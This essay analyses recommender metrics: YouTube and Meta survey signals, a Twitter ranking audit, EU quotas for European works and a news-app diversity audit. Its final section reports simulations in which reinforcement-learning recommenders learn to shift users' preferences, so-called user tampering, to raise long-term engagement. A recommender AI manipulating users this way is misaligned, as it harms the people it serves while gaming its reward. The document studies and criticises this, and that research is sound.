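In 2012 YouTube started using viewing time to recommend videos, and the number of views immediately fell by 20%. Misleading titles are better at getting people to click than at keeping them watching, but people also sit up late watching things they later regret. In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube described a measure for dealing with this, called "valued watchtime". Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only the time they spend on videos with four or five stars counts.

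Suppose someone watches a 10-minute cookery lesson and gives it five stars, then watches a 40-minute argument about football and gives it three. Their watchtime is 50 minutes, but their valued watchtime is 10, because only videos rated four or five stars count towards it. If they had given the football video four stars, valued watchtime would also be 50 minutes. Raising a rating from four stars to five adds nothing, so the measure mainly responds to ratings that move from three stars to four. Viewers may give the extra star because the argument was better or because they have come to expect less from an evening's viewing, and the 40 minutes count either way. The threshold also excludes little if YouTube's viewers rarely give fewer than four stars, as the workshop's experience with five-point scales would suggest.

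YouTube trains a model to predict everyone's survey ratings and sets aside some real answers to test the predictions. This is a sound way to measure prediction error, but it is not a held-out metric, because the answers set aside are to the same question. If viewers had grown fond of worse videos, the model could predict their five-star ratings perfectly, and the test would not detect the change.

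YouTube accepts that viewer satisfaction is not enough for some subjects. In 2021 it wrote that a person may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it does not want to recommend them. For news and science, it therefore asks human evaluators to judge how trustworthy videos are, trains software to imitate their judgements, and lets these override viewing time and surveys. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching those it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Because the evaluators' standard doesn't depend on viewers' tastes, a recommender can't meet it by changing those tastes.

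A video's star rating depends heavily on who watches it. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) report that loyal fans typically click "like" and give glowing survey responses, whatever advertisers or critics think of a video. The Stanford researcher Becca Lewis cited Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People who would have hated the videos were probably not watching. Ratings can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the video, as when viewers organise to submit negative responses. Bergen and Shaw also report that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff. When they wrote, the company was still deciding how a new corporate metric, "quality watch time", would work.

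YouTube's current guidance for video creators still lists survey responses among the signals its algorithm uses to learn a viewer's preferences. According to YouTube, the algorithm has two goals: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch, and to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction. YouTube also groups the signals about a video's performance under appeal, engagement and satisfaction, and its *Search & discovery tips* uses likes and post-viewing surveys as the evidence that viewers enjoyed a video. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Beaupré, a YouTube director, said the weights of these signals differ between people, and even for the same person at different times. For instance, viewing time may matter more on a television, and a like more on a phone.

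The same tips describe the purpose of the whole system as getting people to watch more videos they enjoy so that they come back regularly. Enjoyment is valuable in itself, but here it is also a means to retention, and that connection has shaped Meta's choice of survey questions.

### Meta's model of true interest

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, which helps rank Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos. Each day Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and engineers reduce each answer to a yes or a no.

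The platform's main ranking model predicts how people will engage with each video. The survey model is a small addition that uses those predictions, along with features describing the user's behaviour and the video's content, to estimate the probability that the viewer would answer yes to the survey question. In the final ranking, a high estimate moves a video up modestly and a low one moves it down. Meta also uses the model earlier, to choose which videos become candidates for ranking.

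Using engagement predictions in this way makes sense because the model can learn from a few survey answers which combinations of watching, liking and sharing tend to go with real interest. But it also makes the survey score depend on the signals that Meta wanted to correct. If two videos have the same predicted engagement and one leaves people feeling cheated, the model can distinguish them only by the additional features.

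Before it had the survey model, Meta inferred people's interests with simple rules. On survey answers, the new model did better by three measures:

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos correctly classified (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures are consistent only if about 39% of the videos in the sample matched the viewer's interests. Out of 1,000 videos, the survey model would select about 412, of which 260 would be matches and 152 would not, and it would miss the other 134 matches. This is a clear improvement on the old rules, but those rules were right slightly less often than a model that always answered "no", which would have been right about 61% of the time.

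Meta then ran A/B tests with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Every way Meta tried using the model also improved its "tier 0", or top-level, measure of user retention. The announcement does not include the size of that improvement or the length of the tests. Meta lists bias in how it samples and delivers the surveys as one of several unsolved problems.

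### A survey question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Web and Social Media, another Meta team (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) compared three questions to find which best predicted whether people return. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked a separate sample of users in 18 countries each question just after a recommended video, including videos the users had skipped. They weighted the answers for nonresponse using age, region, activity and time on the platform.

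They then trained a model to predict whether a user would come back to watch videos the next day, at first using only what the platform already knew about the user and the video. The table shows how often the model was right when they added the user's answer to one of the questions.

| Information added to the model | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
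|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely the person is to come back to the platform for similar posts | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning, which Bakhshi and colleagues call Retentive Relevance, gave a statistically significant gain. A rise of five percentage points is large for one answer about one video, even if it is unsurprising that people who say they will return are more likely to do so.

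But that gain comes from knowing a person's real answer, and in a live feed the system has to predict it. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to the question overlapped very little with likes, watch time and other engagement signals, and took this as evidence that the survey adds something new. The low overlap is good evidence of that, but it also means that engagement signals, which are a large part of the live model's input, are a poor basis for predicting the answers.

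The ranking rule leaves the scores of most uncertain cases unchanged. It uses p, the predicted probability that a viewer would answer "likely" or "very likely". If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus, α. If p is below 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p), so the penalty grows as p falls. With invented values of 0.1 for α and 0.5 for β, a video with p = 0.8 gains 0.1, one with p = 0.5 keeps its score, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.1. The team set the upper threshold so that about 80% of predicted positive answers would be correct, and the lower one so that about 60% of predicted negative answers would be. This means viewers might have welcomed roughly four in ten of the videos the rule demotes.

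The team tested the new ranking for 14 days, and sessions per user rose by 0.030 ± 0.026. Bakhshi and colleagues label the changes as percentages in a column heading in the results, but as percentage points in the note below it and in the main text. Sessions per user is a count, which can't change by percentage points, so the figure is probably a relative change of 0.030%. That would be three more sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error from less than one to nearly six. The paper lists only the statistically significant changes and does not give the number of measures examined, so a result this close to zero could partly reflect luck.

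### From long-term value to next-day return

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made broader claims in the October 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* than in the published version, though the main results were the same. In the preprint, they wrote that engagement signals could not adequately capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention" and that the new question would let platforms focus on long-term value. In the published version, they write that engagement signals do not show whether a recommendation supports a future return to the platform, and that the question is informative about "near-term user retention". They also changed their hope that recommenders would align with users' long-term interests and values to a hope that they would align with users' stated interests and values.

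The published version also adds the limitation that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects", but it keeps the subtitle "Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems".

The narrower wording is right, because a short test can mislead even about activity on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the holdout group. A 14-day test would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases. The same could be true for Retentive Relevance, though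 nothing in the results suggests that it was.

### Choosing a question because it predicts return

A company that tries several survey questions and keeps the one that best predicts whether users return has selected for retention before it boosts any video. The chosen question may still sound like it is about the user's interests. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking whether the user benefited, but in Meta's comparison the answers did not predict whether users visited the next day.

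People intend to return to an app for many reasons. Someone learning the guitar from short videos would answer "very likely", and so might someone who opens the app every night and wishes they didn't. Many of the TikTok users who told the company they spent too much time there could truthfully have said they would return the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues' ethics checklist lists the danger of optimizing for retention at the expense of wellbeing. It refers readers to the sections on the live test and its implications for a discussion of such risks, but neither section mentions wellbeing.

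Retention is a better goal than clicks because people who feel tricked by a service often leave it, so an operator that wants them to return has some reason to treat them well. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had at least one survey prediction that correlated with long-term retention, although this depended on the question's wording and on how the platform defined retention. The platforms also found that other questions didn't predict retention, so choosing questions by retention can discard one that measures something people care about.

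Several platforms also experimented with wording to find survey questions whose answers matched their existing measures of low-quality content. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision to demote something. The purpose may be good, but users who answer such a question are supporting a decision the company has largely made already, and their answers should not count as separate evidence for it.

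The interest question did not help predict whether an individual would return, yet Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention. Both can be true because one person's opinion of one video is weak evidence of whether they will return the next day, while a change to every video in the feed may have a small effect on millions of people. A question can also predict return very well without being something a platform should maximize. For example, a question about how often people had opened the app that week would probably predict return.

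### Higher ratings and changed viewers

Meta's main result for the interest model is that ratings went up, apparently on the same question the model had learned to predict. This shows that the model works as designed, which was worth checking because a model can predict old answers well and still fail to find videos that people rate highly. To learn whether people were better off, Meta would also need answers to questions that the ranking had not used.

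In 2022 Facebook used signs of dislike, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would not want to see. According to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, adding this prediction to the ranking raised scores on a "worth your time" survey question by 3.3% and on a question about whether posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. Because the model was trained on signs of dislike, these survey results were better evidence of improvement than a fall in dislikes would have been.

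Neither of Meta's tests could show whether the respondents themselves had changed. In terms of the formula for an average score, the company measured S in both groups and attributed the difference to the videos, x, but exposure can also change the viewers, p. The interest question is especially open to this problem because it asks how well a video matches a person's interests, and the match also improves when those interests shift towards the videos. A teenager who came for football and now watches mostly gambling tips can truthfully report that a gambling tip matches their interests a great deal. The intention to return also grows with habit.

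Two weeks is a short time to change what people like, so most of the difference in a 14-day test probably comes from the videos. The worry is that the feed could change users' tastes after launch. Meta gathers new survey answers every day, and a model retrained on them would adapt to those changes without losing accuracy.

The company could look for such changes by putting the same randomly chosen videos into both groups' feeds and comparing the ratings over time, although a video may also look better or worse because of the ones around it. Long experiments are also possible. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes researchers' work with Meta on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

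Wellbeing questions could be added to any such test, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that the answers seldom change. In the experiments they reviewed, changes to ranking typically shifted measures such as wellbeing and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between those whose feeds were ranked for "meaningful social interactions" and a holdout group that had gone six months without that ranking.

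A large test could detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, though. By the usual statistical standards, a good chance of detecting one requires about 6,300 answers in each group, which a test with 10 million users could easily supply. A difference of 0.01 would require about 157,000 in each group. Narrower questions are more promising, as one platform told the workshop. A platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, and see the reduction in what they report, while their general wellbeing hardly changes.

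### Fewer videos that people dislike

The best argument for putting surveys into a ranking is that they help to remove things people don't want. In the 14-day test of Retentive Relevance, the changes in users' complaints were much larger and more certain than the change in sessions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Videos skipped | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
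| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The simplest explanation for the fall in reports is that the ranking showed people fewer offensive or annoying videos. The fall is about twelve times its margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two weeks of slightly different videos could not plausibly have made people so much more tolerant that they stopped reporting what offended them. Ranking by a survey question can reduce such videos even when the question was chosen to bring people back, because people do not usually plan to return for videos they dislike.

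Part of the improvement is unsurprising because the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so it would learn to demote videos that people reject. Users benefit from this however the model learned it. Facebook saw a similar effect in a 15-day test in 2020, according to documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. When it added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12%, even though users had not been asked to identify misinformation.

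These results support using surveys to remove the worst material. They are less informative about the rest of the feed, because people may regret a viewing habit made up entirely of videos that nobody would report.

### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

YouTube and Meta rank by predicted survey answers combined with engagement, so their tests do not show what would happen if people's own answers determined the order. Researchers outside the companies have tried this on a small scale. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited how Twitter (now X) ranked posts in February 2023. They collected 1,730 completed surveys from 806 users in the United States, some of whom took part more than once.

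A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent).

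The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, both by 0.24. People wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). With "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as −1, the algorithm's political tweets averaged 0.47 and the chronological ones 0.52. The gap is small, but earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the same kind of ranking made people spend more time on the service, so people used it more without thinking better of its political content.

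Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the same tweets, usually about 18 after removing duplicates. They kept the ten that the person had rated highest and broke ties at random. Because they used these ratings to choose the tweets, the timeline was bound to do well on stated preference. It also contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups than Twitter's own ranking, and its tweets left readers happier. These results are informative because the researchers had not selected for them.

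The timeline people chose was calmer than Twitter's partly because more of its tweets matched their own views. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how tweets made readers feel about either group.

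This finding matters for satisfaction surveys in general, because if people give high ratings to content they agree with, a system that ranks by those ratings will show them more of it. Its average score will then rise even if they come to understand their opponents less. Losing hostile tweets from the other side is not clearly a harm, since some readers may reasonably want a break from insults. The pool may also have contained few civil tweets from opponents, because Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it.

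Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets that attacked neither side. It greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more content from their own side. Because many tweets had the same rating, the researchers could add a second standard and still largely give people what they said they wanted. YouTube also applies a second standard when it lets evaluators overrule satisfied viewers, but the researchers applied theirs only to tweets that the reader had rated equally.

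The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats (56% against 43%) than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey. About 31% of the 2,504 people who consented across the four rounds, counting repeat participants each time, dropped out or failed the attention checks. Participants judged individual tweets on a single occasion and never used the new timeline, so the audit cannot show whether months of using a feed built from their answers would have changed what they wanted to see.

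## Diversity quotas: what is offered, what is shown and what is watched

Twitter users who were shown the tweets they said they wanted saw fewer from the other political side, so users may be satisfied with a narrow feed. Some regulators therefore measure the content itself. Under Article 13 of the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as amended in 2018, video-on-demand services such as Netflix must ensure that European works make up at least 30% of their catalogues and give those works prominence.

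One advantage of a catalogue count over a survey score is that a service can't raise it by changing what viewers like. But the count doesn't measure what they watch. A service may offer European films without promoting them, and viewers may ignore the ones it promotes, so the European share can shrink at each step.

### How the Commission counts European works

The European Commission's *Guidelines pursuant to Article 13(7) of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2020), which are not binding, recommend counting titles instead of hours. A film counts as one title, and so does a season of a series. The Commission wanted to avoid a count by duration because it would encourage services to meet the 30% quota with very long series. According to a study it cites, series with more than 26 episodes made up 10% of the television fiction titles produced in the EU but 67% of the hours. The Commission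 also wants a service to reach 30% in each national catalogue, so that a surplus in France cannot make up for a shortfall in Poland.

Counting titles closes that loophole but leaves others. Suppose 280 of a catalogue's 1,000 titles are European. The service can reach 30% by adding 29 European titles, and each counts equally, whether it is an expensive new drama or a forgotten comedy. It can also reach 30% by deleting 67 non-European titles, which gives viewers nothing new to watch.

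The duty of prominence is vaguer than the quota for what services offer, because the law sets no number for what they show. ERGA (2021), the group of European media regulators, notes that Article 13 does not define "prominence", although a recital to the amended directive lists measures a service could take.

### From the catalogue to the screen

The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that collects data on film and television, tracks these shares. In *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues*, Grece (2025) reports that European works made up 46% of the roughly 200,000 different films and seasons on offer in 25 EU countries in June 2025. They made up only 32% of catalogue entries, which count a title once for every catalogue that includes it. This share is lower because the typical EU title appears in fewer catalogues than the typical American one. Works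 from European countries outside the EU, mainly the United Kingdom, account for 10 percentage points of the 32%.

In *Promotion of European works*, Grece and Tran found that 534 of 1,172 catalogues had a European share of 30% or less in February 2025, although the average is above 30%. Many of these catalogues may be within the law, which exempts services with a small audience or turnover and lets governments waive the quota where a service's theme makes it impractical.

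Figures on promotion are older and come from services that rent or sell individual titles. A data company collects them by monitoring the promotional spots on each service's home page, according to Fontaine's *The visibility of audiovisual works on TVOD* (2021). EU titles, which then included British ones, made up 37% of the titles promoted at least once but had 24% of the spots, according to Advanced Television's *24% of films on TVoD are European* (2020). The average EU title therefore got about half as many spots as the average title from elsewhere. A year later the EU share of promotion was 31%, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2021), but the sample of services had changed, so this may not be an improvement. Neither figure covers subscription services, where a recommender may arrange the home page differently for each viewer.

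European content made up 25% of viewing time on Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries from January to September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025). Digital TV News' *30% of EU SVOD viewing time goes to content from the EU* reports that the previous edition put the share at 30%. That edition used a different data supplier, so viewing of European content may not have fallen.

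The gap between European works' 32% share of catalogue entries and their 25% share of viewing does not show that audiences avoid them, because most of the gap comes from counting entries in one case and viewing time in the other. Films make up 72% of the entries in subscription catalogues but only 22% of viewing time. In the catalogues that Grece and Tran compare with viewing, 32% of films and 23% of seasons were European. If people divided their time between films and series as they actually do, but chose within each in proportion to what was on offer, European works would get 0.22 × 32% + 0.78 × 23% = 25% of viewing, the same as their actual share.

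That average hides a large difference between works from the viewer's own country and works from elsewhere in the EU:

| Origin of the work | Seasons: catalogue | Seasons: viewing | Films: catalogue | Films: viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's own EU country | 3% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Other EU countries | 10% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 9% | 8% | 8% |

People watch works from their own country more than the works' share of the catalogue would predict, and works from neighbouring countries less. Edmery, Ene and colleagues (2026) write in *Key trends 2026* that streamers appear to use works from other European countries to reach the quota, and that these works have difficulty attracting a proportionate audience. The problem is greatest in smaller countries, which produce too few works of their own to meet the quota.

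### Cheap titles, old titles and the case for the quota

A title that few people watch isn't necessarily cheap or old. Because the Observatory's figures do not include licence prices or identify the titles a service added to meet the quota, they show only that services could fill their catalogues with cheap titles, not that they do.

The limited indirect evidence points weakly the other way. Grece and Tran found that 40% of the European films in catalogues had never been released in EU cinemas, compared with 60% of the international ones. Age is a poor sign of filler, since films made before 2018 accounted for 39% of all film viewing, according to informitv's *Fiction dominates online video viewing* (2025). Global streamers have also been paying for new work. Edmery and colleagues put the streamers' share of spending on original European content at 24% in 2024, up from 8% in 2020. However,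 about 58% of the streamers' money went to the United Kingdom and Spain, and tax incentives and local demand could explain much of the rise without the quota.

Defenders of the quota can reply that it was never meant to control what people watch. The Commission says it aims to give viewers in every member state access to European works and help those works circulate, and a Slovenian viewer cannot choose a Portuguese film that no service offers. Edmery and colleagues see no reason for viewing to match the catalogue, because services also use their catalogues to attract and keep subscribers, and a niche title may attract or keep a few of them. Governments can also require services to help pay for European productions, and buying old films would do little to satisfy that requirement. *The Audiovisual Media Services Directive*, a paper from SAA, a European authors' society, includes this power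 in what it calls "landmark legislation".

This is a good defence of the quota as a guarantee of supply, but it does not support using the 32% as evidence that Europeans watch a varied range of works. The European Audiovisual Observatory itself goes further than supply in a report on prominence rules, arguing that real cultural diversity exists only if people can actually hear a variety of voices and enjoy a multitude of works.

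### One news app measured at three layers

The Observatory's data are totals for whole countries, but *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) follows individual readers of a mobile news app that personalises its recommendations. The audit compares the topics readers said they wanted, the articles the app recommended to them, and the articles they opened. It covers January to June 2026 and includes 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

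Stated preferences matched clicks only loosely. Among the 698 readers with both kinds of record, 77% had named the category they went on to click most, but when Park shuffled the stated interests among readers at random, the figure was still 62%. On average, only 23% of the categories that appeared in either a reader's stated interests or their top three clicked categories appeared in both.

Park measures diversity in several ways. If p is each category's share of the articles and n is the number of categories that appear at all, then

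normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log n

The result is 1 when those categories have equal shares, and is set to 0 when there is only one. Concentration, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p², so a higher value means a narrower diet. The two can disagree, as three invented readers show:

| Reader's clicks by category | Normalised entropy | Concentration |
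|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The third reader sees only two categories but still gets a perfect entropy score, because the formula leaves out categories that never appear. An app could raise the second reader's score to 1 by dropping two of the three smaller categories, if the reader's clicks then split evenly between the remaining two.

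Across all readers, normalised entropy was 0.835 for recommended articles and 0.540 for clicks. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. If a regulator had capped each category at 40% of recommendations, the app would have complied while more than two thirds of its clicks went to one category.

Part of the difference for individual readers arises because they click on far fewer articles than they are shown. Someone who opens three articles can cover three categories at most, while the recommender may have listed hundreds of articles for them. Park therefore compared each reader's clicks with random samples of the same size from that reader's recommendations. The average gap in entropy per reader had been 0.288. With matched counts it fell to 0.032 among readers with at least five clicks, and to 0.010 among those with at least ten.

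The gap in concentration was more robust. Among 251 readers with fuller records, it was still 0.082 after matching (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.101), and the largest category's share was about 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in recommendations.

Park also reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two mixes of categories and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). If a recommender offered half politics and half sport and the reader opened only politics, the divergence would be 0.31. The average for these readers was 0.471, so their clicks often differed from their recommendations in the share of each category as well as in the number of categories. Some of that difference is due to chance, since two small samples from the same list would also differ.

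These results do not establish that readers were offered variety and turned it down, because the logs do not record whether a reader ever looked at the recommendation list. About 65% of clicks came through the app's headline sections. When readers had a recommendation list for the day, only 11.3% of their clicks were on articles in it. Park would expect 9.1% from lists of the same length drawn from everything the app recommended that day. An audit of the recommender alone would therefore have measured the diversity of a part of the app that accounted for few of the clicks.

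The audit shows how much the diversity of a list can differ from the diversity of what people open. A quota on the list would not close that gap. The audit did not test a quota, so it does not show a Goodhart effect. It covers only one app, and it categorizes items by topic, so it does not measure the range of political views.

### Three slots out of ten

Reordering a feed can open much of this gap without changing any of the items. Suppose a feed has ten slots and a quota requires three of the items to be diverse, under whatever definition the regulator uses. Everyone sees the first slot, and each later slot is 80% as likely to be seen as the one before it, so the probability of seeing slot r is 0.8^(r−1). The ten probabilities add up to 4.46, which is the expected number of items seen per visit.

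If the operator puts the diverse items in slots 8 to 10, they get 0.210 + 0.168 + 0.134 = 0.51 views, or 11.5% of the total. In slots 1 to 3, they get 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 views, or 55%. Now suppose people click on 5% of the diverse items they see and 10% of the others.

| | Diverse items in slots 8–10 | Diverse items in slots 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of slots | 30% | 30% |
| Share of expected views | 11.5% | 54.7% |
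| Share of expected clicks | 6.1% | 37.6% |
| Expected clicks per visit, all items | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Both feeds meet the quota exactly. But moving the diverse items from the bottom to the top reduces the operator's clicks by 23%, so a recommender tuned for clicks would put them at the bottom, even if nobody intended to evade the rule. It would also favour whichever diverse items drew the most clicks, and those may not be the ones the regulator wanted people to see.

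### What a category count leaves open

Even if the operator puts the diverse items at the top and people read them, we could learn little about user shaping from the quota, because it counts categories of item and the recommender can still pick any items within each category.

Some developers are already building quotas into recommenders. Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025) present an open-source toolkit, *Informfully Recommenders*, in which editors can set target counts, such as 50 mentions of one political party and 50 of another. They acknowledge that studies with real users are still rare in this field, so it is unclear how such algorithms affect people.

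A smaller version of that target might require five articles about each of two parties. If the recommender has 20 candidates for each party, it can choose five in 15,504 ways, so about 240 million selections meet the target. All have the same entropy and the same concentration. One selection might explain what each party would do about housing, and another might collect the most infuriating remarks each party's politicians made that week. A recommender tuned for clicks or return visits will choose the selection it predicts will produce the most of them, so a reader could spend a year with a balanced feed and end up despising both parties.

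In the notation used earlier for an average survey score, the quota restricts one property of the feed, x, and doesn't measure users' preferences, p. The operator can't meet the quota by changing p, but also can't use it to tell whether p has changed for other reasons. Only an experiment can show whether varied content or bridging content (posts that appeal to people on opposing sides) changes anyone's attitudes.

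### Counting views, and how to game that count

A better quota would count expected views on every part of the service where people find things to watch or read. In the ten-slot feed, diverse items in slots 8 to 10 would fail a 30% quota of this kind, while the same items in slots 2, 5 and 8 would pass with 31.8% of expected views. The regulator should also set the minimum for each user. Otherwise an operator could show three people in ten nothing but diverse items and everyone else none, and still report an average of 30%.

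Expected views depend on an estimate of how attention falls off down the page, and the operator has the data for that estimate. If the operator claimed that each slot keeps 95% of the previous slot's chance of being seen, instead of 80%, the diverse items at the bottom of the feed would appear to get 24.8% of views without moving. An outside measurement of what people look at would prevent this. But an item can count as viewed just by passing across the screen, so an operator could still give its quota items dull pictures and titles that discourage people from opening them.

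A quota on viewing time would exclude items that people only scroll past. But it would again favour very long series, an advantage the Commission was trying to remove. A service could also meet much of the quota with one hit, since fewer than 0.1% of works account for about 14% of subscription viewing. Autoplay would also help a service meet the quota if the count included programmes that played with nobody watching.

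Viewing time also depends on viewers' tastes, so a service could meet a quota on it by changing those tastes, which would not help it meet a quota on its catalogue. For example, it could raise the European share of viewing by getting people into the habit of watching a European soap every night. Some supporters of the quota would be glad of that, since encouraging a taste for European film and television is one of their aims. Others might want to know whether viewers had come to enjoy more kinds of work or had simply found it hard to stop watching one kind, but the viewing share would rise either way.

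## Simulated recommenders that raise their scores by changing users

A recommender can learn to raise its score by changing its users, without anyone planning it, if its operator trains it on rewards that come long after each recommendation. This is like getting people used to a nightly soap to raise a service's European share of viewing, though that would probably be a manager's idea. Researchers have built simulations in which recommenders learn such strategies. How much this matters depends on how readily real people change, and several large experiments now provide evidence on that.

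### Why planning ahead changes the incentive

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts towards actions that bring more reward in total, including later rewards. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) gives the example of a program playing Pac-Man, which can learn to eat a power pellet because the pellet lets it eat ghosts afterwards, even though the pellet itself earns few points.

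Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them strongly respond more. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over months can therefore increase total engagement by moving users towards those preferences, even if engagement falls at first.

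The earlier switch from the calm feed to the outrage feed shows how far ahead such a system may have to plan. If the outrage feed's average rating climbs steadily from 2.4 to 3.9 over 100 days while the calm feed's stays at 3.8, switching loses 65 rating points over those 100 days. It then gains 0.1 points a day, so the system makes up the loss only about 750 days after the switch.

Researchers call a system myopic if it optimises only the next response, but such a system can still change people. If it shows a casual football fan mostly football because that gets the most clicks today, the fan may grow keener, and football will get even more clicks tomorrow. But training doesn't reward the system for having made the fan keener, so it doesn't teach the system to give up clicks today to bring about that change. Managers may reward such changes themselves if they choose between myopic versions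 by comparing retention over six months.

### A recommender tuned for the wrong user

The simplest of the simulations involves no planning at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent each recommended item as a number, x. The user's true preference, θ, is 0.2, and the recommender starts at 0. After each item the user says whether they would like a higher or a lower number, but the answer depends on a declared preference that past items have altered:

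θ_t = (αθ + x_1 + … + x_t) / (α + t)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call α an addiction coefficient, though a higher value means less addiction. After 100 rounds, the true preference has a weight of one third if α is 50, but less than 5% if α is 5. The recommender moves up or down by ω/t after each answer, and the operator chooses only the step size, ω. The user's satisfaction in each round is 1/(0.00001 + (θ_t − x_t)²), which is highest when the item matches the declared preference.

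In the simulation, the operator knows θ but believes that α is 50 when it is 5, and so underestimates how far the content will change the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and computed the estimated and true total satisfaction over 100 rounds for each. The two totals were strongly correlated (0.8), but the step size with the highest estimate, 0.19, had an estimated total of 61,099 and a true total of 986. A step size of 0.31 would have given a true total of 56,539.

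The formula exaggerates the gap because it rewards near-perfect matches heavily. If the distance between item and preference had been the same in every round, the two totals would correspond to distances of about 0.04 and 0.32. The exact figures also need caution because, by the published equations, a recommender that showed 0 every time would have a true total of about 367,000, over six times the best the paper reports. Yet the random draws should have included steps small enough to come close to this total.

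That recommender, which never changes its item, illustrates user shaping well. The user's satisfaction rises from 36 in the first round to about 9,900 by the hundredth, although the user has asked for a higher number every time. Even the "true" satisfaction in this model is satisfaction with the declared preference, so the model does not count the user's ending up far from 0.2 as a loss.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves warn against treating the example as compelling evidence of Goodhart's law in practice. It better supports their criticism of the common practice of testing recommenders on a fixed set of past data, which cannot show how users will change once the recommender is running.

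### Provoking partisans to win later clicks

In the second simulation, the recommender does plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" as a system manipulating a user's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. To show that software could learn this, they built a recommender that offers each simulated user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click, and its only information is, for each source, how many articles it has offered and how many the user has clicked on.

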